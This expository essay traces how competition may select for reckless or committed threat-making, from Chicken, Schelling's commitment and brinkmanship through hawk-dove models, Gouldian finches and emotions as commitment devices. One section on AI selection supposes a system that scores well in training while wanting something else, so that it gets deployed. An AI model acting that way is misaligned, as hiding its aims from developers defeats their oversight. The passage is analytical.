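# Selection for reckless and threat-making preferences under competition

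## Threats, commitment and what selection acts on

Competition may select for reckless and threat-making preferences. When two agents want something that only one of them can have, the one that will risk disaster, or that cannot go back on a threat, can often make a cautious rival give way. If agents that win this way also last longer or leave more copies of themselves, they should become more common over time. Economists, biologists and students of nuclear strategy have worked on parts of this argument since the 1960s. More recently, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies train, compare and discard many systems while competing hard with one another.

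The argument combines a claim about bargaining, that recklessness wins encounters, with a claim about evolution, that winning encounters makes a trait spread. Either claim could be true without the other.

### The game of Chicken

Two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. Each can swerve or drive straight on. A driver's favourite outcome is to drive straight while the other swerves. His second choice is for both to swerve, his third is to swerve alone and look a coward, and his last, by a long way, is to crash. Any numbers in that order will do. Each figure in this table is the payoff to the driver who chooses the row.

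| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0 | −1 |
| **Go straight** | 1 | −100 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices such that neither player would gain by changing only his own. Chicken has three. In two of them one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and in the third both choose at random. The table doesn't determine which driver swerves, so each has to guess what the other will do. If *p* is the chance that the other goes straight, then going straight is worth (1 − *p*) − 100*p* on average and swerving is worth −*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one in a hundred, so a driver who thinks the chance is higher than that should swerve.

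Each driver's best choice therefore depends on what he believes the other will do, and a driver can convince the other that he won't swerve. The Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?* quotes a 1965 passage in which Herman Kahn, a theorist of nuclear war, describes how. The skilful player gets into the car drunk, wearing very dark glasses, and throws the steering wheel out of the window once he is going fast. For the other driver, *p* is now 1. He swerves, because swerving loses him 1 and going straight loses him 100. Kahn noted that this works only if the other driver is watching and isn't throwing out his own wheel at the same moment.

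The winner has lost an option, but he is no braver and wants just what he wanted before. Losing an option can help him because another person predicts what he will do and acts on that prediction. It could never help someone deciding alone, since he can always ignore an option he does not like.

### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining around this idea. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself" (Schelling, 1980). In a later recollection, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he traced the idea to his time in graduate school and called it commitment, the name it still has. A committed party is bound in advance to an action, even if taking it will leave them worse off at the time.

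In his simplest example, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he really would rather walk away. He shows the seller the bet. The price is then $16,000, unless the seller can get more elsewhere or refuses out of spite.

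The trick can easily fail, and Schelling spent many pages on how. The seller might pay the third party a little to cancel the bet. The seller might never learn of the bet, in which case the buyer has given up his freedom for nothing. Or both sides might bind themselves at once. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. If the two sides bargain face to face, whoever says the words first wins. If they bargain by post, two final offers can cross in the mail, and then there is no sale, although both would have gained from one.

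He also imagined that only some people belong to the cult that considers the words binding, and that everybody knows who they are. Only members can commit themselves, which gives them an advantage over outsiders but not over each other. This example contains much of the evolutionary problem, because a member's success depends on how many other members there are.

A threat is a kind of commitment. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) define it as a response rule (if you do this, I will do that) whose threatened action would hurt both sides. If the rival goes ahead anyway, carrying out the threat only adds to the threatener's losses, so a rival who thinks that far ahead will not believe it. Being bound to the threat solves this problem, but the threatener must then carry it out whenever it fails to deter the rival.

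### Brinkmanship

Some threats are too terrible for anyone to commit to carrying them out. Schelling's example is a man in a rowing boat who threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows. The companion does not believe him. But if the man rocks the boat, so that it might tip over whether or not he wants it to, the companion has a reason to row.

Schelling calls this brinkmanship: deliberately creating a shared risk that one does not fully control. He describes the brink as a curved slope that grows steeper and more slippery towards the chasm, rather than a cliff edge where one can stand safely and decide whether to jump. If two people are roped together on such a slope, each can put pressure on the other by stepping further down. Such a threat is also less dangerous to make. A government that threatens certain war and is defied must either fight or lose its credibility,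 whereas one that creates a one-in-twenty chance of war will most likely avoid it.

The contest is then over who will accept more risk. Suppose one side gains 1 if it holds out and the rival yields, loses 19 if disaster comes, and gets 0 if it concedes. On average, it does better by holding out as long as the chance of disaster is below one in twenty. A rival with the same payoffs, except that disaster would lose it 99, should give up at one in a hundred, so it should concede first as the risk rises.

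Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2022), apply the standard theory to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's naval quarantine raised the chance that someone would start shooting. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. On this reading, Khrushchev was less willing than Kennedy to bear the rising risk. Dixit and colleagues put numbers into a model of the same crisis and concluded that the crisis came very close to the brink.

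Pauly and McDermott object that the theory neglects the people making the decisions. After an accident a leader still has to decide whether to escalate, so chance alone does not start the war. They argue that brinkmanship works because a frightened or humiliated leader might choose what a calculating one never would, and each side knows this about the other. If they are right, much of what looks like a device for taking the decision out of human control actually depends on leaders' emotions.

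### Three traits that are easy to confuse

In a collection of his writings from the Hudson Institute, Kahn describes a kind of opponent who would have an important edge in negotiation. This opponent is "reckless, absolutely determined," and either mad or good at pretending to be. The description combines several different qualities.

Risk tolerance is readiness to accept a chance of a bad outcome for a chance of a better one. Willingness to fight is readiness to enter a conflict and accept the losses it brings, which may be certain. Commitment is being unable to back out of a threat once the rival has triggered it.

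A lawsuit over a car accident can illustrate the difference between tolerating risk, wanting a fight and being committed to a threat. One claimant refuses a settlement of $10,000 because he would rather have a 40 per cent chance of winning $20,000 in court. He tolerates risk, and he settles if his lawyer tells him that the chance is really 10 per cent. Another claimant knows for certain that her legal costs will exceed anything she can win, but goes to court because she wants the other driver to answer for the accident. She is motivated by a taste for the fight rather than for risk. The insurance company dislikes both uncertainty and trials, yet it may go to court over a small sum because, as Schelling observed of insurers, it has to carry out its threats to keep its reputation for the next accident. Better odds would not change its decision, but the chance to settle secretly might, since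 nobody would see it give in.

In brinkmanship the traits are harder to tell apart. The side in the earlier example, which would hold out until the risk reached one in twenty, would hold out longer if it enjoyed gambling or if it valued the prize more. The standard theory, as Pauly and McDermott describe it, treats willingness to take risks as a sign of how much a side cares about the stakes. The difference hardly matters to an opponent trying to guess who will yield, but it matters a great deal to anyone asking which traits competition selects for, because a reckless agent will take risks elsewhere too, while an agent that values one prize highly may be careful about everything else.

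### Selection, fitness and preferences

Whether such traits spread depends on selection. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) summarizes Darwin's argument as three conditions. A population changes when individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do. Lewontin did not specify how inheritance must work, so it could happen through culture as well as genes. He applied the conditions to anything that varies and reproduces, from molecules to species.

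Selection does not require a struggle over something scarce. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster makes up a growing share of the population. A threat would gain nothing there, because threats benefit the agent making them only when its gain depends on another agent giving way.

Selection favours types with higher fitness, the material payoff that determines how often a type survives or gets copied. An agent's preferences are what it acts to obtain, which can differ from fitness. In *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, the economist Alger (2023) explains that individuals inherit preferences, which guide their choices, and that those choices determine their fitness. Evolution need not end with agents that simply want to maximise their own fitness.

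In Alger's example, two people fish in one lake, and each can see what the other wants. Each chooses an effort, and the more one fishes, the less the other gets for an extra hour. If both want only to maximise their own fitness, both choose an effort of 4 and each earns 16. If one of them is instead spiteful, and counts each unit of the other's fitness as half a unit of loss, the spiteful one fishes harder, at about 4.52. The other anticipates this and cuts back to about 3.87, because extra fishing is now less worthwhile. The other then earns about 14.98, while the spiteful fisher earns about 16.02, slightly more than each of two fitness-maximisers would, despite not trying to maximise fitness.

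The gain is tiny, and it disappears when two spiteful fishers meet, because both overfish and each earns about 14.8 by the same formulas. But while spiteful fishers are rare, they hardly ever meet one another, so on average they do better than the rest and their share grows.

The same averaging explains how a disposition can spread even though it sometimes loses badly. Say an animal that never backs down has 100 contests. In 95 of them the opponent yields and it gains 1, and in the other five they fight and it loses 10 each time. It finishes with 45. A more careful animal that gains 0.3 each time finishes with 30. Even if some of those fights are fatal, the disposition survives in the other animals that have it. Biologists later used the hawk-dove game to work out how far it can spread before the animals that have it mostly meet each other.

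A preference can thus commit an agent in the same way as the missing steering wheel. A committed type has preferences that make it fight no matter what its opponent does. A flexible type chooses its best reply to what it expects its opponent to do, which against a committed type is often to yield. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, trace this link between preferences and commitment back to Schelling and to the economist Robert Frank, who proposed that emotions such as anger bind people in this way. They also note that opponents must be able to see the preference, at least in part, and that where they can see it, others may learn to fake it.

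### Where selection might act in AI

Lewontin's recipe does not specify who or what does the selecting. *The selfish machine*, an essay on evolution and AI, compares human choice among AI systems with the breeding of domestic animals. Darwin's breeders could select only on what they could see, and people who choose among AI systems are in much the same position. They also choose in more than one place.

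Training is one process that can select for preferences in AI systems. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats an AI system as a bundle of "cognitive patterns", computations that push it towards certain actions. In reinforcement learning, developers score the system's behaviour, and an algorithm strengthens whatever produced the high scores. If grabbing trash earns reward when trash is in view, the pattern behind the grabbing gains influence. This is selection only in a loose sense, since a training run usually alters one system step by step, without parents and offspring. There is still a gap between fitness and preferences. A system that wants high scores will behave well in training, but so may a system that wants something else entirely and sees good scores as the way to be put into use, and developers cannot distinguish the two by their scores alone.

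Selection may also act on whole models. Developers test several candidates and release only some, and users then move to the systems that serve them best. This is the level that most resembles breeding, especially when a developer builds the next model from the last successful one. Selection may act on companies too. Some attract money and customers, others shut down or are sold, and rivals copy whatever seems to have worked.

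Selection at different levels can favour different traits. Lewontin described a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that outgrows the normal kind inside the cell but kills any mould that carries only the mutant kind. In AI, training might reinforce stubbornness that customers then reject, or a company might win its market by taking risks that no user would have chosen.

The question is whether, under competition at any of these levels, agents that tolerate more risk, fight more readily or bind themselves to their threats become more common than cautious agents that can still back down.

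## 1973 to 1982: fighting and yielding in the hawk-dove game

An animal that competes for food, territory and mates plays something like Chicken many times, against many opponents, whereas Kahn's driver plays it once. The animal's wins and losses affect how many offspring it leaves, so animal contests are a natural place to study how common a reckless type can become.

Biologists, by contrast, were puzzled by the restraint animals show in fights. A male that wins may gain a mate or a territory, so one might expect selection to produce deadly weapons and males that use them. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) listed counterexamples in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*. In many snake species, rival males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but do not attack when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. The Arabian oryx's horns point so far backwards that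 males must kneel to fight.

Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know whether restraint in fights could benefit the individual animal. The usual explanation was that restraint protected the species, because all-out fighting would injure too many animals. But if one snake in a population of wrestlers starts to bite, it will win more mates and pass on the habit, regardless of the effect on the species. Maynard Smith and Price allowed that selection between groups could matter in special circumstances.

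### A strategy that resists invasion

Their main tool was the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can outperform. A strategy here is an inherited rule for behaving in a contest, and the animal need not understand it. Write E(A, B) for the average payoff, measured in offspring, to an animal that plays A against an opponent that plays B. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

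1. E(I, I) > E(J, I)
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I), and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

While J is rare, almost every opponent is an I, so the first condition compares how well I and J do against I. The second condition applies when they do equally well. J may then spread by luck until J animals begin to meet each other, and at that point I must do better against J than J does against itself.

### The stable share of Hawks

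*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) gives the simplest version of the contest. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. An injury reduces an animal's payoff by C. When both use the same strategy, each wins half the time. The table gives the average payoff to the animal in the row, first in general and then for V = 4 and C = 10.

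| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

When C is larger than V, the payoffs have the same order as in Chicken. Suppose a share *p* of the population are Hawks and animals meet at random. A Hawk then earns *p*(V − C)/2 + (1 − *p*)V on average, and a Dove earns (1 − *p*)V/2. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the Hawk's advantage:

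(V − *p*C)/2

Hawks do better than Doves when the Hawk share *p* is below V/C and worse when it is above. The Hawk share therefore moves toward V/C, where it is stable. If V is larger than C, Hawks do better whatever their share, and Doves disappear.

With V = 4 and C = 10, the stable share of Hawks is 40 per cent. Two Hawks meet in 16 per cent of contests, and only those contests become fights. Hawks and Doves both earn 1.2 on average.

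The population also returns to the mix after a disturbance. If a disease kills so many Doves that Hawks make up half of the survivors, Hawks meet each other more often and earn 0.5, while Doves earn 1, so the Doves' share recovers. If Hawks fall to 30 per cent, they earn 1.9 against the Doves' 1.4, and their share rises again.

Maynard Smith and Parker note that a population could reach the same 40 per cent in another way, with every animal attacking in 40 per cent of its contests. Any alternative does equally well against that strategy, so its stability rests on the second condition. Against a mutant that attacks with probability *q*, the stable strategy earns 5(0.4 − *q*)² more than the mutant earns against itself, which is positive for any *q* other than 0.4. Both populations have the same amount of fighting, so counting fights would not distinguish a population with a permanent minority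 of committed fighters from one in which all animals are equally aggressive.

Selection removes neither fighting nor yielding in either case, but it leaves the population with a lower average payoff than it could have. If all were Doves, each would get 2 instead of 1.2, and injuries account for the entire difference. An all-Dove population cannot last, though, because the first Hawk to appear in it gets 4.

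More dangerous fights make Hawks rarer. Keeping the prize at 4 and changing only the cost of injury gives these results:

| Cost of injury | Hawks | Meetings that are fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 80% | 64% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 1.2 |
| 40 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 |

The population does worst when the harm from an injury is about equal to the value of the prize. Beyond that point, animals do better on average with deadlier weapons, because fewer of them risk a fight.

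Weapons evolve too. In *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, Király, Varga and colleagues (2024) built a model in which animals inherit both fighting ability and a readiness to fight, and the opponents' abilities determine who wins and how badly the loser is hurt. As long as fighting ability changes much more slowly than behaviour, the share of Hawks multiplied by the cost of injury stays equal to the value of the prize. The last two rows of the table show this, since 40 per cent of 10 and 10 per cent of 40 are both 4. The researchers had suspected that evolution would make fights safer, but in their model it can also make them more dangerous, depending on how ability affects injury. Behaviour adjusts to compensate in either case.

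All of this assumes that the population is large and that strategies spread according to their average payoffs. In a very small population, luck and the harm done to rivals also matter. If agents instead copied whoever had just done better than them, Doves would keep turning into Hawks, because when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 4 and the Dove gets 0. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* finds that under its copying rule the all-Hawk population is the only stable one, no matter how badly its members do. Such a rule is more plausible for people or companies than for snakes.

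### Fighting back

Hawks benefit from meeting Doves because Doves always give way. Maynard Smith and Price had first simulated a more complex contest on a computer, in which animals took turns using harmless or dangerous tactics. Each dangerous move had a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning scored 60 and serious injury scored −100, with smaller scores for scratches and time saved.

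They compared five strategies. Hawk always attacked, and Mouse ran away from any attack. Bully attacked, but backed down if the opponent kept fighting back. Retaliator used harmless tactics unless attacked, and then fought. Prober-Retaliator did the same, except that it occasionally attacked without provocation to test whether the opponent would retaliate. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each pairing.

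A population of Hawks could not last, because a Hawk among Hawks averaged −19.5, while a Mouse among them averaged 19.5 by leaving. Retaliators averaged 29 against each other, and a Hawk among them averaged −18.1. Restraint could therefore benefit the individual, provided it came with a readiness to hit back. Retaliator's rule (if you attack, I will too) is a threat in the sense of the previous section, and Retaliators rarely have to carry it out against each other.

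Among Retaliators nobody attacks, so a Mouse, which would never fight back, gets the same payoff of 29 as a Retaliator. The two also do equally well against a Mouse, so the second ESS condition doesn't break the tie. Selection therefore neither favours nor opposes retaliation while nobody attacks, and Mice can accumulate by chance. Once they exceed 7 per cent of the population, Prober-Retaliators do better than plain Retaliators.

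A second problem was that the game had another stable outcome, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. Maynard Smith and Parker credit Gale and Eaves with finding it in 1975. With the 1973 payoffs, the mixture is about 58 per cent Hawks and 42 per cent Bullies, each earning roughly 20. A Retaliator in this population would earn only about 11. The same animals with the same weapons could therefore settle into an orderly population or a violent one, and Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that the outcome would depend on how their ancestors had behaved.

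Hawk itself becomes stable under more extreme conditions. It is stable if each dangerous move has a 90 per cent chance of causing injury, because striking first is then a huge advantage. It is also stable if retreating is as harmful as being injured, as it might be for a male that fights only once in its life. In the hawk-dove table, more serious injuries discourage fighting only because a Dove can retreat unharmed and compete again.

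Maynard Smith and Price also considered what would happen if animals could recognise a Hawk in advance. The best reply to a Hawk would be to leave at once, so an animal would benefit from looking insanely angry. If many animals faked this anger, others would benefit from calling their bluff. An animal might therefore gain from a madness that could not be faked. Their possible example was musth, a periodic state in adult male elephants, when a dark fluid runs down the face and other elephants keep away. Economists later worked out what happens when opponents can recognise committed types. In the basic hawk-dove game, animals cannot recognise a Hawk in advance, so a Dove yields only after the Hawk attacks.

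### Holding out and going to the brink

In some contests, called wars of attrition, neither animal is injured and the one that persists longer wins. Each animal in effect sets a limit on the time and energy it will spend. The contest ends when the animal with the lower limit gives up, so both spend that much and the other takes the prize.

No fixed limit can be stable. If everyone gives up at a cost of 3, a mutant that holds out until 3.1 wins every time. If everyone holds out for longer than the prize is worth, a mutant that leaves immediately does better. Maynard Smith and Price showed that the stable limits vary at random, with probability density

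*p*(*x*) = (1/V)e^(−*x*/V)

This means the chance of quitting in the next moment is the same however long the contest has lasted. With a prize of 4, about 37 per cent of animals would spend more than 4 to win it. Every limit in the mixture must have the same average payoff. One of them is to quit at once, which earns nothing, so that average is zero. On average, then, the two contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth, even though neither is injured.

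Maynard Smith and Parker described another contest, the "graduated risk" game, which closely resembles Schelling's brinkmanship. Each animal has a limit on how far it will escalate, and the risk that one of them is seriously injured rises with escalation. If neither has been injured when the lower limit is reached, the animal with that limit retreats. The stable population is again a mixture. With V = 4 and C = 10, the greatest risk of injury that an animal will accept averages about 29 per cent. About 15 per cent of animals retreat before their risk reaches 10 per cent, while 30 per cent continue past 40 per cent. If C is 40 instead, the average falls to about 9 per cent.

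Of these games, this one is the closest to selection for risk tolerance. Bold and timid animals persist together in it, much as Hawks and Doves do in the simpler game. But the bold animals need not like risk, since their limits just happen to give the same average payoff as everyone else's.

### Owners, intruders and the strong

So far the opponents have been interchangeable, but in a real contest one of them usually got there first. Maynard Smith and Parker considered a rule that biologists call Bourgeois, in which an animal fights like a Hawk if it is the owner and yields like a Dove if it is the intruder. If each animal is the owner half the time, with V = 4 and C = 10, Bourgeois animals average 2 against each other, because owners keep the prize and nobody fights. A Hawk among them averages 0.5, since half of its opponents are owners who fight back, and a Dove averages 1. Bourgeois is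 therefore stable, and its members do as well as those of an all-Dove population, which Hawks could invade.

The convention that intruders give way to owners is stable as long as both animals can tell which of them is the owner and follow the same rule. The owner doesn't have to be stronger or value the prize more. The opposite convention, in which owners always give way to intruders, is stable for the same reason.

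When the opponents differ in strength, or in what they stand to gain, there is usually a "common-sense" ESS in which the weaker animal, or the one with less to gain, leaves. Funnel-web spiders vibrate the web before a fight, which reveals their weight, and the lighter one retreats. A spider that would probably lose can win if a small lead weight is glued to its back. Fights still break out when opponents misjudge each other, because each may then think it is the stronger.

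However, Grafen (1987) argued in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that respect for ownership can break down because of the animals that own nothing. If only owners breed, territories last a long time and vacant ones are rare, an intruder that always yields will probably leave no offspring. It has almost nothing to lose by fighting, even to the death, and a win would bring it a territory that others will respect. The convention has therefore raised V and lowered C until Hawk is again the better strategy. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It also applies to deference based on adult size, because the smallest animal will always be the smallest, but not to deference based on age, because a young animal can expect others to defer to it later.

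Male speckled wood butterflies avoid the problem because they hold patches of sunlight on the woodland floor, where one patch may disappear and another may open up within two hours. Grafen expects real fights over long-term territories. His desperado, an animal without a territory, behaves as recklessly as any Hawk but has no special taste for risk or combat. It fights because caution would gain it nothing, and it would stop if it found a territory.

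### Contests with an audience

Animals often watch other animals fight. In 2001 the biologist Rufus Johnstone added these spectators, or eavesdroppers, to the hawk-dove game. An eavesdropper yields to an opponent that won its last contest and attacks one that lost. Johnstone found that eavesdropping increased violence, though many researchers had expected it to reduce violence because eavesdroppers can avoid dangerous animals.

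Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, give formulas for the stable mix in his model. With V = 4 and C = 10, the population is 40 per cent Hawks, 46 per cent eavesdroppers and 14 per cent Doves. The share of Hawks is still exactly V/C, but eavesdroppers, which attack half the time, have replaced most of the Doves.

| | Without eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers |
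|---|---|---|
| Choices to attack | 40% | 63% |
| Meetings that are fights | 16% | 33% |
| Average payoff | 1.2 | 0.37 |

Eavesdroppers avoid some fights. If 63 per cent of choices were attacks and animals paired off blindly, about 40 per cent of meetings would be fights. But a win brings both the prize and a reputation that makes the next opponent more likely to yield. This justifies more aggression because the reputation, as Johnstone was quoted saying in Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*, "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource".

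Baker and colleagues looked at two conditions that weaken the effect. If eavesdroppers misread past contests so often that they are practically guessing, fighting falls back towards its ordinary level. If animals mostly meet close relatives, Doves replace Hawks entirely, because a Hawk's victims are then likely to share its genes.

### Red and black finches

The Gouldian finch, an Australian bird, is the clearest candidate for Hawks and Doves in the wild. Its head is usually red or black, the colour is inherited, and red males are more aggressive. Kokko, Griffith and Pryke (2014), in *The hawk-dove game in a sexually reproducing species explains a colorful polymorphism*, called it the first real example of inherited hawk and dove strategies in an animal population. They argued that red birds can invade a black population but do badly once they become too common.

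Pryke and Griffith explain why in *Socially mediated trade-offs between aggression and parental effort in competing color morphs*. They experimentally varied the level of competition around the birds and the size of their broods. Red males cared for their young about as well as black males when there was little competition, but cut back sharply on care or abandoned it when there was a lot. They still held the better nest sites, but they raised fewer and weaker offspring than black males.

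Red males sometimes have the advantage. In wild populations, Brazill-Boast, Griffith and Pryke (2013), in *Morph-dependent resource acquisition and fitness in a polymorphic bird*, found that red males held better nest sites and produced more fledglings, even after accounting for site quality. That fits the theory if red birds were still scarce enough for aggression to benefit them, but the finding alone doesn't show that they were. Separate genetic support comes from *Genetics and evidence for balancing selection of a sex-linked colour polymorphism*, which reports signs that selection has kept both colours in the species.

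The original game assumed that each type copies itself, but red and black finches can interbreed. In breeding experiments, mixed parentage cut the survival of offspring by more than 30 per cent, and mortality among the daughters was 43.6 per cent. Birds therefore do better when they choose mates of their own colour. Kokko and colleagues found that both colours persist only if enough birds do so, and that the persistence of red birds makes the whole population significantly smaller, much as Hawks lower the average payoff in the simple game.

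The finches support the idea that an aggressive type can do well when rare and badly when common. They do not test the formula V/C, because neglect of their young, rather than injury from fighting, limits the red males' success. Biologists still disagree about how strong this evidence is. In 2026, *Genomic and neurobiological bases of variation in fighting strategies in gamecocks* described empirical support for the classic hawk-dove scenarios as lacking.

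## 1987 and after: emotions as commitment devices

Maynard Smith and Price had suggested that an animal might gain from a madness it could not fake. In 1987 two American economists, Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank, made a similar case for ordinary human feelings. Someone who loses his temper, or who cannot enjoy money he got by cheating, does things he would not do if he calculated coolly. Both economists argued that this may make him richer, because other people take his feelings into account before dealing with him.

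### Anger for threats, gratitude for promises

Promises have the same weakness as threats, because keeping one when the time comes only harms the person who made it. In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, Hirshleifer (1987) proposed that gratitude makes people keep their promises and anger makes them carry out their threats, even when they would be better off not doing so.

Suppose Ben could turn Ann's £100 into £200, and he promises to give her £130 of it if she lends him the money. Once he has the money, he would do better to keep it all. If Ann expects him to do that, she keeps her £100 and he gets nothing. If she knows he would be grateful enough to repay her, she lends him the money and ends up with £130, while he ends up with £70.

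Now suppose Ann wants to build a shed. It would be worth £50 to her but would cost Ben £30 in lost light, so he threatens to sue. A lawsuit would cost her £60 and him £40, and would not get the shed removed. If Ben only weighed costs and benefits, he would not sue once the shed was up, so Ann would build it. But if she knows he would sue in anger, she expects to lose £10 overall and gives up the idea. His temper saves him £30 but costs Ann £50, leaving them £20 worse off together, whereas his gratitude made them both better off.

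Hirshleifer distinguished feelings like these, which respond to what the other person has done, from steady goodwill or ill will. If Ben simply hated Ann, he would sue her over something whether or not she built the shed, so she might as well build it. Anger deters her because it depends on what she does, which makes an angry person more like a Retaliator than a Hawk. The spiteful fishers in Alger's example, by contrast, have constant ill will, which benefits them only by making them fish harder.

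Economists are still working out how emotional threats work. *Credible Threats* (2025) presents a theory in which spoken threats act through beliefs and emotions and can have large effects where the standard analysis predicts none.

### Honest people, mimics and the cost of looking

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, began with blushing. A blush can give away a lie, but people trust someone they know to be a blusher, and their trust can be worth more than what the lie would have gained. In his 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*, Frank extended the argument to other emotions. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* that guilt restrains a person from cheating when cheating would benefit him, and anger makes him punish a cheat regardless of the harm to himself.

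These emotions benefit the person who has them only if other people can detect them. Frank's book illustrates this with a numerical example in which people pair up for a joint venture and either partner can cheat. Honest people never cheat and dishonest people always do. The table gives the payoff to the person in the row.

| | Honest partner | Dishonest partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 4 | 0 |
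| **Dishonest** | 6 | 2 |

If dishonest people can perfectly mimic the signs of honesty, everyone has to take a partner at random. With a share *h* of honest people in the population, an honest person earns 4*h* on average, and a dishonest one earns 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 4*h* + 2. The dishonest always earn 2 more, so honesty dies out. If instead everyone can recognise honest people at a glance, the honest pair up with each other and earn 4. The dishonest are left with one another and earn 2, so they die out.

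Frank thought the truth lay in between. Suppose that telling the two types apart takes effort, which lowers a person's payoff by 1. An honest person who checks finds an honest partner and earns 4 − 1 = 3. One who doesn't check earns 4*h*, so checking is worthwhile only while *h* is below 75 per cent. Below that level, honest people check their partners and earn 3 while the dishonest earn 2, so honesty spreads. Above it, nobody checks. At 90 per cent, for example, an honest person earns 3.6 and a dishonest one earns 5.6, so dishonesty spreads. The population therefore moves towards 75 per cent honest from either side.

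Honest people and cheats both persist because people stop checking for cheats when there are few of them. When checking costs less, the share of cheats is smaller. At a cost of 0.4, honest people would settle at 90 per cent of the population. But if checking costs more than 2, an honest person who checks earns less than a cheat, and honesty disappears.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, attribute evolutionary success in Frank's model to the ability to commit and to identify committed partners. The need to identify partners is a problem for applying the model to anger. Honest people do well because other honest people seek them out, but nobody looks for a business partner with a bad temper. Ben's temper works on Ann because she already lives next door to him, and she would choose a calmer neighbour if she could.

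### What a readiness to reject is worth

In the ultimatum game, players do not choose their partners. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, say £10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money will accept £1, so a proposer who knows this offers £1 and keeps £9.

Suppose a few responders get so angry at any offer below £4 that they reject it. A proposer who recognises one of them should offer her £4, because keeping £6 is better than getting nothing. She then never has to reject anything. A proposer who does not recognise her offers the usual £1, and she rejects it and gets nothing. If proposers recognise her with probability *s*, she earns £4*s* on average, while someone who accepts everything earns £1. Her temper is therefore an advantage if proposers recognise it more than one time in four.

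Rejecters also affect the offers that strangers get. A proposer who knows nothing about the responder can offer £4 and be sure of keeping £6, or offer £1 and keep £9 only if the responder accepts. Offering £4 earns more on average once more than a third of responders are rejecters. Above that share, a rejecter always gets £4, while an accepter gets £4 from proposers who don't recognise her and £1 from those who do. Unlike Hawks, rejecters do better as they become common, because responders never bargain with each other.

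Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, simulated a population in which offers and thresholds (the lowest offers responders would accept) could evolve in small steps. When proposers never saw a responder's threshold, thresholds and offers stayed low. As proposers saw thresholds more often, average thresholds rose, and proposers also offered more to responders they knew nothing about. Even when recognition was unreliable, a modest tendency for high thresholds to bring better offers could raise thresholds and offers across the population.

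Akdeniz and van Veelen also pooled data from laboratory experiments. In eight that recorded people's thresholds, more people had a threshold between a quarter and a half of the money than below a quarter. If rejecting offers were only harmful, and people did it by mistake, the lowest thresholds should be the most common. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that being a rejecter must bring some benefit. The data do not show how people get it, and it could come either from a readable face or from a reputation among neighbours who deal with each other repeatedly.

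Other experiments removed the strategic reason for rejecting. In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009) used a game in which a responder who rejects an unfair offer loses her own share while the proposer keeps his. Between 30 and 40 per cent of responders still rejected, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the standard game. The rate was similar when the proposer would never find out. About half of the usual rejections seem to depend on hurting the proposer. The rest look more like the result of the kind of emotion Frank and Hirshleifer described, which people cannot switch off when it is useless.

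### Reading strangers

Frank and two psychologists, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, tested whether people can detect such dispositions. In the main part of their 1993 experiment, strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour. Each person then privately decided whether to cooperate with or cheat each of the other two in a single game with the same structure as the joint venture above. Each also predicted what the others would do.

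The players cooperated 73.7 per cent of the time. When they predicted that someone would cooperate, they were right 80.7 per cent of the time, a little better than random guessing. When they predicted cheating, they were right 56.8 per cent of the time, much better than the 26.3 per cent expected from random guessing.

The players could judge each other by more than their faces. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993), a companion paper, reports that some groups could promise to cooperate, although nobody could enforce the promise. But players also knew that the game was coming, so they had a reason to deceive each other. Many studies of first impressions lack this incentive, which is why Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) set out to replicate the experiment. They also found that people could predict each other's choices better than chance.

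That evidence is about honesty. The closest test for anger is *Predictably Angry*, by van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2017). They photographed responders before telling them anything about the ultimatum game they would play. They then showed other people pairs of photos, each with one responder who had rejected a low offer and one who had accepted. These observers picked out the rejecter roughly 55 times in 100, compared with 50 for random guessing.

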